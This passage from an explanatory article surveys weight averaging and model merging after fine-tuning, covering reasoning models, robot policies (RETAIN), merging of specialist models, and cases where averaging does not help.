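Averaging lowered both. Dang and colleagues write the averaged weights as δw₀ + (1 − δ)w_t, where w₀ is an early checkpoint and w_t a late one. Their δ is the share of the earlier weights, so α = 1 − δ. The early checkpoint was saved after the first epoch of fine-tuning, so here α = 0 means a lightly fine-tuned model rather than the base model. The researchers tried δ from 0.1 to 0.9 (α from 0.9 to 0.1) and found a middle range where the averaged model beat the late checkpoint on Pass@1 and the early one on Pass@K. They settled on δ = α =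 0.5.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, averaging improved Gemma's results by 5 to 7 per cent when the system could choose among many attempts, and the averaged model's lead over the late checkpoint grew with the number of attempts. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, also made the attempts more varied, but it lowered the accuracy of each attempt and did not bring Pass@K up to the level of the final averaged model at any stage of training.

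The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts and gets a reward for correct answers. It improved more steadily and with less data than either the final checkpoint or an early one. Dang and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a toy problem with several equally good strategies. They prove that two standard algorithms end up using only one strategy. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, one of these algorithms, REINFORCE, can keep the variety it began with but can't add to it, so any variety has to be there before reinforcement learning starts.

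Most of these tests used new problems of the same kind as the training data. One went further, testing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after five epochs of training on 114,000 questions in mathematics, science and coding. Averaging the checkpoints from the third and fifth epochs improved both Pass@1 and Pass@K on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, but the result is weak evidence at best because the test had only 30 problems. The study also didn't check whether the model kept its abilities outside mathematics, and averaging two fine-tuned checkpoints can't be expected to restore abilities lost in the first epoch.

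### Robots that learn a new task

A general robot policy is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It typically combines a vision encoder, a language model and, in some designs, an "action expert" that produces the movements. Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, so laboratories often fine-tune these policies on fewer than 100, which makes overfitting easy.

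Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, first measured how fine-tuning harmed a policy in the LIBERO robot simulator. They took a policy trained on 117 tasks and fine-tuned it on about 45 demonstrations of a new task, such as putting two mugs on two plates. As training went on, the policy got worse at its old tasks, and eventually at the new task too. It also did much worse on the new task when objects were moved or the background changed. A lower learning rate slowed the forgetting but made the policy worse at handling these variations.

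Their method, RETAIN, averages the policy's weights from before and after fine-tuning, with two refinements. Where the original training data are available, the policy trains on a mixture of old and new examples before the averaging. In the real-robot experiments, 20 per cent of the mixture came from the old data. The other refinement gives each part of the policy its own α:

θ_part = (1 − α_part)θ_pre,part + α_part θ_ft,part

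where the parts are the vision encoder, the language model and the action expert. On the mugs task, performance depended mostly on the language model's α, which worked best at 0.8, while the other two parts did best with their fine-tuned weights unchanged. In three simulated tasks, averaging only the language model did about as well as averaging everything.

The real-robot tests used two new tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting plates in a drying rack. These are the numbers of trials behind the results:

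| | Real robot arm | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of each new task | 50 (whiteboard), 100 (plates) | about 45 |
| Trials in the familiar setting | 10 | 20 |
| Trials in a changed setting | 10 | 50 |
| Trials on old tasks | 44 | 200 |

The ordinary fine-tuning methods scored 70 to 80 per cent on the real robot in the familiar setting, but averaged 30 to 50 per cent in new scenes with different objects, backgrounds or camera angles. RETAIN scored above 60 per cent on plates and close to 80 on the whiteboard, and it matched the original policy on old tasks. Adding the old training data improved nearly all of these results.

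Real-robot trials are slow, and the small number of trials leaves wide margins of error. If each policy had 20 trials across the two test scenes, a 50 per cent success rate would have a standard error of about 11 points. The gap between 40 and 80 per cent is probably real, but a 10-point gap between two versions of RETAIN could easily be due to chance.

The scoring may also favor RETAIN because it gives partial credit. A policy got 0.2 for picking up the eraser, 0.4 for approaching the board, and full marks only for erasing at least 90 per cent of the text. Yadav and colleagues observed that ordinary fine-tuned policies tended to do the whole task or none of it, while RETAIN usually completed at least part of it. A score close to 80 per cent therefore doesn't mean the robot cleaned eight boards in ten. In one failure, the robot picked up the eraser and dropped it on the board instead of wiping.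 In another, it kept trying to grasp a plate until time ran out.

The researchers needed some shifted data to choose α, so they chose it on one changed scene and tested on two others. On the real robot they tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and 0.5 worked best in three of the four cases. In the simulator, the best values were between 0.7 and 0.9, and averages close to the base policy scored almost zero because the base couldn't do the new task. For the call-outcome specialist, the best values were only 0.2 to 0.3, but its base model already chose the right label about half the time. These results suggest that α needs to be larger when the new task is further from what the base model can do.

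RETAIN's benefit also depended on how broad the base policy's training was. Yadav and colleagues compared base policies trained on about 20,000 robot recordings, on about 76,000, and on the 76,000 plus a large private collection. On the plates task, averaging's advantage in new scenes grew with each increase in data, while performance in the familiar setting hardly changed.

RETAIN can also add tasks one after another. The policy is fine-tuned on the plates task, and its weights are averaged with the base policy's. It is then fine-tuned on the whiteboard task from those averaged weights, and the result is averaged with them. This second averaging doesn't dilute the plates training by another half, because both sets of weights already include it. When tested on both tasks afterward, the policy did better than one fine-tuned on mixed data without averaging. Two tasks are too few to show how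 many could be added this way.

### Merging several specialists

Merging specialist models into one could remove the need for a router. Laskar and colleagues tried this with TIES, which discards small weight changes. If specialists changed a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps the direction with the larger total change. The merged model didn't perform as well as a single model trained on all the tasks, and merging four specialists instead of three didn't raise the average score.

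In *Train Together or Merge Later?*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced an additional problem with averaging the weights of robot policies to how the policies represent movements. Policies represent movements as rescaled numbers, and each specialist may use the scale of its own training data. If 0.5 means 5 centimetres in one specialist and 1 centimetre in another, it has no consistent meaning in the averaged policy. In one simulated scene, the body of a robot using a merged policy drifted 54 centimetres from where it should have stayed. With a common scale, it stayed within 0.1 centimetres.

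Researchers fine-tuned a specialist for each of 18 simulated kitchen tasks and ran 50 trials per task. The average success rate of four merging methods rose from 17.0 to 52.8 per cent when every specialist kept the base policy's scale and its layers for reading and producing movements. On ten longer tasks, the methods scored zero without this constraint and 14 to 28 per cent with it. On the 18 tasks, the separate specialists averaged 65.6 per cent, and a single policy trained on all of them averaged 58.1 per cent. Of five merging methods, only the best, at 58.9 per cent, matched the single policy.

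Zhang and colleagues did better by using the first camera image and the instruction to select the specialists that seemed relevant, then merging only those. That raised success on the 18 tasks to 64.7 per cent. But on the ten longer tasks the system selected 1.08 specialists on average, so it was mostly routing each task to a single specialist. Its good results are therefore better evidence for choosing the right specialist than for merging many.

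*Agentic-VLA* (2026) averages the weights of similar specialists only to get a starting point for further training. It attributes its success to the specialists' shared base policy and small weight changes, and to the further training, which can correct a poor average.

### When averaging is the wrong tool

Weight averaging can restore abilities that a model loses in fine-tuning, but some fine-tuned models lose none. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune PaliGemma, a 3-billion-weight Google model that handles images and text, to answer questions about photos. They tested it on nine shifted datasets, with changes such as reworded questions, edited photos and blurry pictures taken by users.

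| Model | Familiar questions | Average of nine shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, zero-shot | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.3 | 62.6 |
| Averaged (WiSE-FT) | 71.4 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on every shifted set, and the averaged model was worse than the fine-tuned one on all of them. On familiar questions, the averaged model scored about halfway between the original and fine-tuned models, so those two don't seem to have had complementary strengths. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did no harm here because it kept the model's structure and training objective, whereas fine-tuning an image classifier usually changes both. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) reports the same figures for the averaged model, so it isn't independent evidence that averaging failed.

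The result resembles the failure on tumour images, where CLIP was barely better than guessing, though PaliGemma was far from useless before fine-tuning. A developer can detect both cases by testing the base and fine-tuned models on a few shifted examples before averaging them. If the fine-tuned model does better on every test, there is no reason to average.

A uniform α can also work poorly when fine-tuning changes a model's purpose. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) tries to restore general language and vision skills to robot policies by averaging them with the vision-language models they came from. Using the same α for all the weights gave poor trade-offs between describing a scene and acting in it. The paper reports better results from deciding for each component of the weight changes whether to keep it. RETAIN's task was easier because its base model was already a robot policy.

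Averaging also requires both sets of weights. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service usually has neither set, so can't average them unless the developer offers to do it. Averaging can't add knowledge that neither model has, such as this year's product list.

A system that can tell which requests are off-task can avoid the compromise of weight averaging. A firm that fine-tunes with LoRA can store one base model and switch on the small set of added weights only for the specialist's own task. Full fine-tuning changes the base model's weights directly, so there is no separate addition to switch off. In *ReasonCACHE* (2026), full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Llama on mathematics problems substantially reduced its accuracy on three general tests.

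Another option is to limit forgetting during training. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) compares such a method with WiSE-FT on OPT-1.3b, an older language model, after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. At the same level of forgetting, models trained with the constraint learned slightly more, by 0.006 to 0.008 nats (a unit of prediction loss), but the differences weren't statistically significant with three training runs each. Developers can also combine the two methods by averaging a constrained model with the base model.

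Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, argue that any single set of weights may have to trade general ability against specialisation. They leave the specialist unchanged and add a small network that corrects its output. A gate sets how much of the correction to apply for each prompt, from none on the specialist's own task to all of it on general requests. In their main test, on six specialists built from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this recovered 93.4 per cent of the base models' average score on general benchmarks and kept 99.5 per cent of the specialists' scores in their own fields. The correction runs for every token and, as with a router, depends on the gate classifying each request correctly.
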